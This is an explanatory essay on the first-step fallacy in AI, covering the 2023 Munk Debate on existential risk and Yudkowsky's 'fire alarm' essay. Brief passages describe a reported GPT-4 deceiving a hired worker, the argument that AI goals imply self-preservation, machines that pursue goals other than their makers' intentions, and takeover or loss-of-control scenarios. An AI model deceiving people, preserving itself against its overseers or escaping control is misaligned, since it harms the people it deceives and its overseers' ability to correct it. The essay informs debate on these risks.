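# The first-step fallacy in debates over AI existential risk and AGI timelines

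## What the first-step fallacy is and where the idea came from

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of inferring from a limited early success that the remaining steps to the goal will follow. The usual illustration is a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. He is a few metres closer, but climbing higher will never get him there. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have made the charge since the 1960s, at first against researchers who saw a program that played poor chess as the beginnings of a machine that could think.

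The goal now in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers regard AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If the successes of recent years are not real progress toward AGI, it may be far off and the worry premature. Skeptics argued along these lines at the Munk Debate on AI in 2023. They dispute the continuum premise, which is the assumption that narrow intelligence (competence at a single kind of task, such as chess) and general intelligence lie on one line, so that any gain on a task is a gain toward AGI.

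### Early success, then difficulty

The idea came out of machine translation. By 1954 the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had produced a mechanical dictionary, which converted words one by one into their counterparts in another language. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who surveyed the field in 1960, recalled that researchers had solved many problems fairly easily in the first year, so many of them thought a working system was close. They had overlooked that the solved problems were the simplest ones and that the few remaining were "very hard indeed". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus treated this account as a sort of paradigm for AI research in general.

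Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and began it with four predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but in 1997. Dreyfus compared the predictions with existing programs two years before Simon's deadline.

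In 1956, a group at Los Alamos wrote a chess program that played legal moves on a reduced, six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw announced their own chess program in 1958, and forecast that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves. The only improvement Dreyfus could find in the nine years since Los Alamos was that machines now played on an eight-by-eight board, though still poorly.

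Research on theorem-proving followed much the same pattern. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Its successor could solve puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river, but by the end of 1962 Newell conceded that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. In 1960 H. Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this did not happen. Dreyfus summed up the pattern as "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

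Dreyfus also offered an explanation for this. The programs worked by what he called "counting out", running through the possibilities one by one, which is feasible only when there are few of them. In chess the possibilities multiply with every move, so a program has to discard most of them unexamined, and every rule for doing so either threw away good moves or left too many to search. On Dreyfus's account, a human player avoids this problem by first noticing something, such as an undefended rook, and only then counting out moves. If this is right, getting better at counting out does not make a program better at noticing, and its early successes come only from tasks that require no noticing.

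Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a well-known anthology of early AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward flying to the moon. AI might lie on a continuum like that of velocity, where each gain is harder as one approaches the speed of light, or it might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. The anthology opens with the continuum view, placing existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence" and observing that nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle" along it. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's defence of the search for the philosopher's stone. The parody is fair, since a project can be hopeless even if nobody has proved it.

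### The weak reading and the strong reading

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, credits Bar-Hillel with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step", which Dreyfus shortens to "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel complained to a group of AI specialists that people who get a computer to do something new believe that "the remaining steps are nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". Bar-Hillel thought the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little was far smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

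Bar-Hillel objects that the goal is further away than it looks, but he does not deny that the first step leads toward it. His remark supports the weak reading of the fallacy, the claim that early success does not guarantee eventual success. Dreyfus thought him "too generous". He argued that calling something even an easy first step requires reason to believe that further steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal. He found no such reason in the AI work of the 1960s, whose steps might even be "strides in the opposite direction". His argument is close to the strong reading, the claim that success on particular tasks is no evidence at all of progress toward general intelligence. Dreyfus still held both views in 2012, when he wrote that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting a project's ultimate success, and that there is no reason to think AI research is making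 progress toward its goal.

Dreyfus's best case for the strong reading is STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in the early 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT split each sentence at cue words such as "times" and "equals", replaced the pieces with variables and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it split the sentences differently and tried again. The method worked because the pieces of an algebra problem must fit together into soluble equations, a constraint that ordinary conversation lacks. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", the program would multiply "number of" by "I went to the movies". Bobrow nevertheless called STUDENT a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus thought Bobrow had succeeded by choosing a task without ambiguity, the main difficulty of language.

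The two readings need different support. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak reading, and someone who accepts it can still think AGI is likely within a few years. The strong reading is a claim about evidence. A success is evidence for a method if it would have been less likely had the method been a dead end. The tree-climber's success fails this test, because he would get up the tree just as easily whether or not trees led to the moon. STUDENT's success arguably fails it too, but Dreyfus had to examine how the program worked to show this. His finding does not apply automatically to the next program, which may have succeeded for better reasons. To dismiss all such successes in advance, a critic needs to identify a barrier, such as common sense, that current methods could not pass however much they improved.

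The current version of the fallacy owes much to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists it first among four fallacies behind AI's recurring cycles of overconfidence and disappointment. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, an early large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), each of which someone had hailed as a step toward something much larger. She quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have from the start been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its far end, so that even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. She also repeats his attribution of the lunar analogy to his brother Stuart, an engineer, whose version has a monkey climbing the tree. The analogy had already appeared without attribution in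 both the RAND paper and the 1972 book, although Dreyfus thanks Stuart in the RAND paper for helpful suggestions.

Bar-Hillel objected to an inference that one can see is bad without knowing anything about how intelligence works. Mitchell's heading for the fallacy, "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence", instead states the continuum premise itself. That premise is a claim about the world, and it may well be false, but a critic needs evidence to show that it is. As evidence, Mitchell points out that neural networks often learn shortcuts, meaning statistical associations in their training data that yield correct answers for the wrong reasons. Networks had beaten human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" in this way, without acquiring the general skill that the name suggests. She described it as a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data would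 fix this or whether something more fundamental was missing.

The first-step fallacy is easy to confuse with two related ideas. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a crowd, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. It concerns which tasks are difficult, not what success at one of them proves. Ordinary trend extrapolation projects a series of measurements forward and can go wrong for other reasons, whereas the first-step fallacy requires only one success and a belief about where it leads.

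### Common sense as the barrier

Both Dreyfus and Mitchell locate the barrier in common sense, and the standard example is again Bar-Hillel's. A boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." An English reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen without noticing the alternative. Bar-Hillel attributed this to the reader's knowledge of the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, since only a playpen could hold the box. A dictionary lists both meanings and grammar permits both, so a translation program needs a fact about the world to choose between them. Other sentences would require other facts, with no obvious end to the list.

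Checking the neighbouring words for "toy" is not always enough to tell which meaning of "pen" is intended. Dreyfus shows this with a harder story in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*. John sits on the floor beside his pen, draws a picture with a red pen, and afterwards finds his toy box inside the pen. Clues to both meanings appear close together, so only knowledge of the objects can settle which one is intended.

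Dreyfus went much further than Bar-Hillel. If someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be a tiny device inside a fountain pen, and knowing the ordinary sizes of things leads the reader to the wrong answer. So the context determines which facts matter. Researchers in the 1970s tried to supply contexts too, by writing out stereotyped situations such as a restaurant meal or a birthday party, but the program still needed common sense to work out which situation it was in. Dreyfus concluded that what people share is a set of social skills rather than a body of facts, and that writing those skills out as facts is a task "one cannot even begin".

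If correct, that conclusion is enough to establish the strong reading, at least for programs that work from explicit facts and rules. It does not obviously apply to a system that learns patterns of use from examples, since nobody has to write out the background for it. Mitchell's claim is more cautious. She takes common sense to include the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causality and other agents, along with the ability to form abstractions and analogies, and writes that "no one yet knows" how to capture these in machines. She was describing the state of research in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a later result could overturn her claim.

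### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, answered the RAND paper in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He saw that the paper's argument for a discontinuity in intelligence rested heavily on the claim of "success and subsequent stagnation", and he denied the stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes. Later contributions came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could do neither, and an onlooker who judged them by their flying would have concluded that aviation had stagnated. AI had likewise moved from complete demonstrations to technical problems. Dreyfus had also drawn most of the programs he discussed from a single anthology of the earliest work. While his paper was in press, a newer chess program by Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus later admitted the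 defeat but called himself a rank amateur and pointed out that the program had since lost every tournament game it played for two years.

Part of the dispute was about arithmetic. Dreyfus had contrasted chess with checkers, where he said a program could explore "all possibilities" up to twenty moves ahead. Papert replied that even five options at each turn would produce 5<sup>20</sup> lines of play, or about 95 trillion, and that a computer taking a few microseconds over each would need centuries for a game. Checkers programs had to be selective too, so the two games differed at most in degree, not in kind. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus changed the phrase to "all plausible moves".

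Papert's most lasting objection concerns size. He wrote that even if the failures did show the tasks to be beyond the computers of the day, one could still ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Dreyfus never asked this. Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier. Turing barriers are absolute limits on what any finite machine can do, theory barriers are gaps in current knowledge, economic barriers are shortages of money and computing power, and people barriers are shortages of talent. He thought intelligence depended on a large store of knowledge, so small programs by lone researchers were bound to disappoint, mostly because of economic and people barriers. Dreyfus had attributed the same disappointments to a Turing barrier. A string of failures is not enough by itself to show which barrier caused them, and to that extent Dreyfus was reading as much into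 early failure as his opponents had read into early success. None of this refutes the weak reading, which Papert had no need to deny.

Later events partly supported both Papert and Dreyfus. Mitchell recounts that the optimism of the 1960s and early 1970s gave way to the first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and enthusiasm, only a few years after Papert had declared that there was no stagnation. She attributes the revival of neural networks around 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods, and the chips, at least, support Papert's point about capacity. But these networks are not enlarged versions of the Logic Theorist, and Dreyfus had said that a discontinuity would call for "entirely different techniques". He had not expected this particular technique to succeed. The networks descend from the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the late 1950s, and in 1972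 he had called enthusiasm about its future "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy".

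## How skeptics argue from the fallacy to low near-term risk, and the replies

The first-step fallacy is about what counts as evidence of progress, so on its own it cannot show that AI is safe. A skeptic who wants to get from one to the other needs an argument along these lines:

1. Today's AI systems succeed at particular tasks.
2. Such success does not show that we are on the route to AGI.
3. Nothing else shows that AGI is near.
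4. If AGI is not near, AI poses no existential risk worth acting on now.

The conclusion is that AI poses no existential risk worth acting on now. Some skeptics defend all four premises, while others reach much the same conclusion in other ways. Both kinds took part in the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, where four scientists argued before a Toronto audience over the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

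Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies machine learning, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, spoke in favour. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun spoke against. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and, like Bengio, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before they went on stage, and the Canadian news site The Hub published the transcripts.

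### Mitchell's case and LeCun's

Mitchell came closest to defending the whole argument. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the event, quotes her as accepting AI's "incredible advances" but not "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, she added that similar predictions in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong, and that no substantial scientific evidence now pointed to superintelligent machines. But Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed several histories of the field, found that some but not all of the first AI researchers expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. John McCarthy was apparently one of the optimists. According to Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine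 in ten years.

In her interview, Mitchell also gave a reason to expect a barrier. People learn how the world works by intervening in it from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down. A language model learns passively from text, so she did not think it could have that kind of knowledge. She added that such systems have no desires or agency and are tools that people use.

Mitchell's example was a widely reported story that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out bots) and had lied to him. She looked into it and found that a person had typed everything in and had suggested using a hiring site, and that the model had no web access. The success turned out to be smaller than it had first seemed, much as STUDENT's had. But GPT-4 lacked web access only because of how people had set it up for that test,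 so this was not a barrier in the sense that matters here. Tegmark complained the same day that companies were already connecting their models to the internet, and developers have since built agents that browse, write code and work for long stretches unsupervised.

LeCun's confidence about safety, by contrast, does not depend on AGI being far away. He expects people to build human-level AI, but he told Griffiths that language models are "missing essential components" that making them larger will not supply. He therefore accepts that success with language does not show the route to AGI. He compared the safety problem to making turbojets safe, which took an enormous amount of engineering and worked. He expects AGI to be developed gradually rather than to emerge one day. Engineers will first build systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment)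 where they can switch them off, and make them smarter bit by bit. He also sees no reason why such machines would want to dominate anyone. He thinks that desire comes from being a social species with a hierarchy, and that orangutans lack it because they are solitary, though clever.

LeCun also said that if people cannot build AGI safely, they will not build it. He pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which looked promising until their developers gave them up as too dangerous. This is the weakest part of his case, because in the same interview he called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", and companies were selling them anyway. He could reply that these systems are too weak for that to matter and that more controllable ones will replace them. Still, the example suggests that commercial pressure can put a product on the market before its safety problems are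 solved, which was Tegmark's complaint.

The turbojet comparison is also limited because engineers made jet engines reliable partly by studying the ones that failed. If the first serious failure of a superhuman AI could be irreversible, developers might have no chance to improve the design. According to Video Highlight's summary, Tegmark answered that gradual refinement works for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. LeCun replies that no single step will be large enough to cause an irreversible failure, but this prediction could be wrong.

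### Whether success at tasks counts as progress

Nobody at the debate denied that AI systems succeed at particular tasks. Skeptics claim that this success does not show we are on the route to AGI. That is true on the weak reading of the fallacy, but success may still make AGI more likely, so the argument for low near-term risk needs something closer to the strong reading.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the strong reading in an April 2021 forum discussion of Mitchell's paper. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern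 without further training. The same network can translate a sentence or do a simple sum, depending on the examples, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

This is better evidence than STUDENT provided, since a developer cannot pick a convenient task when the user makes one up afterwards. A skeptic may reasonably answer that the training text already contained examples of most such tasks, so the model has less to work out than it seems. Researchers can test this by setting problems that did not exist when they trained the model. Bengio told Griffiths that current systems could solve puzzles of kinds they had not been trained on, although they did badly on some, and concluded that researchers had worked out "part of the equation".

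The blog post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021) accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but objects that even narrow techniques often transfer. DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which also learned chess and Atari games. The post also offers a guess that if chess is 0.001% of general intelligence, GPT-3 is about 1%, and points out that 1% is closer to 100% than to 0.001% in orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is right, but the guess depends on the continuum premise, because a percentage of general intelligence makes sense only if all the abilities being compared lie on one scale. The point about transfer does not depend on that premise, though it covers only games with clear rules and scores.

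*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a more theoretical case for the skeptics. It argues that general intelligence must meet several constraints, including embodiment, causal reasoning and cultural transmission, and that these belong to different levels of description. It relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1974 that the categories of sciences such as economics do not translate into those of physics. The paper concludes that, because no constraint reduces to another, addressing one of them "does not by itself constitute progress toward addressing the others".

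Even if that is correct, it does not establish the strong reading. A project that needs five things and has one of them needs only four more, so meeting one constraint is progress toward the whole even if it does nothing for the rest. Irreducibility alone also does not prevent progress on one constraint from spreading to others. No law of physics defines money, but a printing press can still produce it. Likewise, one method of training might improve a system's grasp of both causes and culture without any law connecting the two. The paper's case therefore depends on its separate arguments that progress at a lower level cannot carry over to a higher one.

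The opposite assumption is just as easy to make. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs past human level to a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI, which it describes as well understood. A theory of the endpoint may help rank possible systems, but it does not show that improving today's methods will keep producing higher-ranked systems, which Dreyfus and Mitchell doubted.

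### Whether anything else shows that AGI is near

Tegmark's main evidence was that researchers had recently been too pessimistic about progress. He told Griffiths that only three years earlier, most of them had thought machines would take decades to master language and pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Mitchell's history shows researchers being too optimistic, so the two histories suggest that experts are bad at predicting when breakthroughs will come. That should trouble anyone who is sure that AGI is far off as much as anyone who is sure that it is close. Tegmark also said that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even by the next year, and both dates have passed.

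LeCun thought the surprise was mostly among the public. People outside the field notice when a company releases a product, whereas researchers had seen the underlying advances two or three years before. But at least one leading researcher was surprised too. LeCun said that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had recently shortened his estimate for human-level AI from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20.

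Bengio had also changed his mind. He said he was moved by recent gains that came from "scaling up computing and data size" rather than from a scientific advance. This bears on Papert's question about much larger machines, because if more capacity alone produces abilities that experts had thought decades away, then a failure at a small scale is weak evidence of a barrier. Concluding that more scale will supply whatever is still missing would still be a first-step fallacy, and Bengio did not conclude that. He said the systems lacked deliberate reasoning, which he called "System 2", and that finding the missing ingredients might take a few years or decades. LeCun added that every exponential trend eventually levels off, although he did not know when this one would and admitted that it had lasted longer than expected.

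Since 2024, developers have released language models that reason at length before they answer. This is at least a version of what Bengio said was missing, and it arrived at the early end of his range. It is unclear whether anything else is missing.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) tabulated the four positions in the debate and at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The poll shows that some specialists took the possibility seriously in 2023, but it is a poor measure of the probability.

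Even if this evidence is no good and nothing else shows that AGI is near, the argument still has a gap, because its last premise applies only if AGI is not near. A lack of evidence that AGI is near suggests that it is far off only if such evidence would probably have turned up by now if AGI were close. Similarly, a clear scan is a good reason to think a patient has no tumour only if the scan would have shown one. Mitchell said that she saw no evidence of AI becoming capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every aspect of life in any near future. To conclude that AGI is not near, she would also need some idea of what the last years before AGI would look like. She tries to provide this in her account of common sense, where she identifies something that ought to appear first. Without such an account, the sensible conclusion is that nobody knows whether AGI is near, and Mitchell herself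 said that she could not possibly predict what AI would be like in 500 years.

### Whether a distant AGI would leave nothing to do

Bengio rejected the last premise. He told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because societies respond slowly. His example was climate change, on which decades had passed with little done. He thought the work has to start now, "whether it's three years or 30 years". The resolution did not mention a date, so a threat 30 years off would have counted.

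The best defence of the premise is LeCun's remark that making human-level AI safe today would be like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. If nobody knows what the system will look like, research now may be wasted. But LeCun also told Griffiths that he had thought of a possible way to make AI safe, although nobody had built it and he did not know whether it would work. Bengio responded on stage that if LeCun was proposing solutions, "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Governments can also prepare by setting up a regulator, and universities by training specialists, without knowing how AGI will work.

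According to von Wendt, Mitchell argued in her defence that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms AI is already doing. In the interview she worried that it could also deprive people of some of the technology's benefits. Both effects are possible, but whether they are worth accepting depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, and an estimate of when AGI will arrive does not settle that.

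*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts an argument of Mitchell's that does not depend on dates. In an earlier Munk podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she contended that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions, and so would not wreck the world by taking a request too literally. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a confidence trickster does with his victims. Bengio said it was very hard to get a machine to do what its makers intend, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. Mitchell's argument rules out a disaster caused by a machine misunderstanding its instructions, but not one caused by a machine that understands them and pursues a different goal.

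Much of the remaining disagreement was over the burden of proof. Tegmark wanted AI companies to show that their systems are safe before selling them, as drug companies must. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence of the threat before anyone treated it as real. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but regulators deciding what to allow commonly use a rule like Tegmark's when a mistake would do great harm. They can refuse a medicine, for example, without knowing that it is dangerous.

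Tegmark's rule still needs some reason to suspect serious harm, or it would apply to every new product. He suggested three ways AI could cause such harm. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person might use one to kill as many people as possible, or companies and armies might hand over decisions to AI until people had lost control. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, found this largely speculative and said Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction. That is fair criticism of a short speech, though the three routes are specific enough to investigate. Mitchell considered only the malicious user plausible and thought the layers of protection in modern society would stop such a person.

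How much suspicion is enough depends on the size of the risk, and the two sides barely engaged with each other on that question. Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent", which almost anyone could accept. LeCun called it negligible. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The first-step fallacy alone can't justify a figure anywhere near that low. Doubt that current methods lead to AGI is a reason to lower the estimate, but lowering it that far would take extraordinary confidence in a barrier.

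### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket-holders. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but the corrected tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

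This is very weak evidence of who was right, or even of who was persuasive. Von Wendt did not know how many people had returned the emailed ballot, and those who did may have differed from those who voted in the hall, which could easily explain a three-point shift by itself. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in opposite directions. We also can't tell from the result which argument worked, since a listener could vote against the resolution because Mitchell had convinced her that superintelligence is a fantasy or because LeCun had convinced her that engineers will make it safe.

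### The four debaters since

Mitchell has continued to collect examples of AI failures. By the spring of 2025 she had discussed AI hype at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and one of her examples was ChatGPT's failure to draw a room without an elephant in it. The chatbot assured her that the picture contained no elephant. Narayanan and Mitchell explain in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. The example is a good warning against taking a fluent answer at face value, but it is weak evidence of a barrier, since a developer can remove the problem by connecting the two parts.

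LeCun's position has changed less than his field has. At a World Economic Forum discussion in 2025, while still at Meta, he called generative AI very useful but not reliable or controllable enough, and predicted that a new kind of AI would emerge within three to five years. That new kind of AI would not necessarily be AGI, but someone who expects the missing components that soon has little reason to be reassured by their absence today. LeCun's optimism therefore now rests almost entirely on his claim that engineers can make the new systems safe.

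Tegmark has moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In PodRocket's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued that governments should prohibit superintelligence until developers can build it safely, can control it, and have strong public support. Ball, his opponent, is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a research nonprofit, to develop AI that can explain and predict without pursuing its own goals.

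## Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why progress toward AGI is hard to judge

In 2017, six years before the Munk Debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a lack of signs that AGI is near does not show that it is far off. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opposes waiting to work on alignment until some event makes it clear that AGI is coming. He argues that no such event will happen before AGI exists, and that researchers' sense of how far off AGI is is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

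### The smoke-filled room

The title draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, and the other groups stayed even when it made them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. If three students together had each behaved as students did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>).

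Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* gave two main causes for such results. One is diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes that somebody else will act. The other, which the 2017 essay relies on, is pluralistic ignorance, where each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and so sees only calm faces.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by ending this standoff. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember an alarm that had signaled a real fire. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He suspects that many people who call themselves too uncertain about AGI to act are really in the students' position. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same odds they do and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier,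 their hesitation was not about the odds. This test is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can reasonably be more willing to act when others will help.

### Why researchers misjudge the distance

Yudkowsky draws his historical cases from flight and nuclear energy. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but the two of them flew two years later. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting net energy from splitting atoms "moonshine". In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

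In Yudkowsky's view, "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and people can feel that way whether the technology is fifty years away or two. Such an estimate need not be a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of rolls remaining is 20 at the start, and it is still 20 just before the last roll. Similarly, if a technology depends on an insight that could come at any time, a sensible forecaster might keep saying "fifty years" until the week the insight arrives.

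Yudkowsky also thinks most researchers are badly placed to see a breakthrough coming, because its timing depends on what the best-informed group knows. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi knew it would probably work, but a physicist outside the project had no reason to change his mind.

Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Work at the frontier is always hard, so its difficulty today is weak evidence of how hard the same work will be in ten years. This argument is strongest for tasks that researchers can already do with effort, and weaker for something like common sense if nobody yet knows how to begin, because better tools may not supply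 the missing idea.

Some forecasts do not seem to rest on any model of progress. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and they gave the same chance within 121 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so they should all be automatable by the time machines can do every task. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, since the researchers asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to last especially long. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is framed are not worth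 much.

### The two-year question and the Winograd schemas

A panel of well-known researchers at a conference agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%.

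Yudkowsky concluded that if the panelists could not say what was impossible in two years, they should not be confident about ten. This is a little unfair, because he had asked for the exact limit of what was possible, and a person can be sure that AGI will not arrive in two years without knowing whether a robot will be able to handle the dishes by then. But the panelists' silence does suggest that they had not based their confidence on working out what the next few years would bring.

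The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test, similar to Bar-Hillel's problem with the box in the pen, made of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Answering correctly seemed to require knowledge of how objects fit together. Examiners used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a crude rule such as picking the nearest noun would score only 50% on average, while people score about 95%.

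According to Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best of six systems scored 58% in a 2016 contest on pronoun problems similar to Winograd schemas. In 2018, systems built on BERT, an early language model, did no better on a version of the test than always guessing the most common answer. By June 2019, another system had scored 89% on that version. On the main collection of schemas, the record rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November.

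The panellist was therefore right, since by Yudkowsky's count the two years ended in about late 2018, but the forecast would have been wrong if it had covered another year. Yudkowsky thought it already looked doubtful in 2017, because of an unexpected "big breakthrough" and a paper reporting scores of up to 70%. But according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the original collection until 2018, and that one scored 57.1%. The 2017 result was probably narrower than he thought. The large improvement came later, and it would have been hard to predict from the poor scores of 2018.

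Passing the test also did not show that machines had common sense. In a 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find clever tricks "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Later researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the main collection. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" goes with roofs far more often than with trees. Existing models scored significantly lower when another group tightened the scoring and corrected for such clues and for leaks from the training data. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues, who include the test's main defenders and the builder of the system that scored 72.5%, concluded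 that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. They were judging the models of that period, but their point about the test applies to any model that passes it.

### How the essay relates to the first-step fallacy

The history of the Winograd test supports both Yudkowsky and the critics of the first-step fallacy. Machines passed the test sooner than some people expected, but passing it did not show common sense, contrary to what others had assumed.

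Yudkowsky himself argued, as the critics do, that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because researchers do not know in advance how much thought a task requires. He thinks the main lesson of Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov was that chess did not need general methods. He read AlphaGo's success at Go differently because its methods looked fairly general, although he did not think they would scale to AGI. Like Dreyfus with STUDENT, he looked at how the program worked before deciding what its success meant. He therefore accepts the weak reading of the fallacy but not the strong one.

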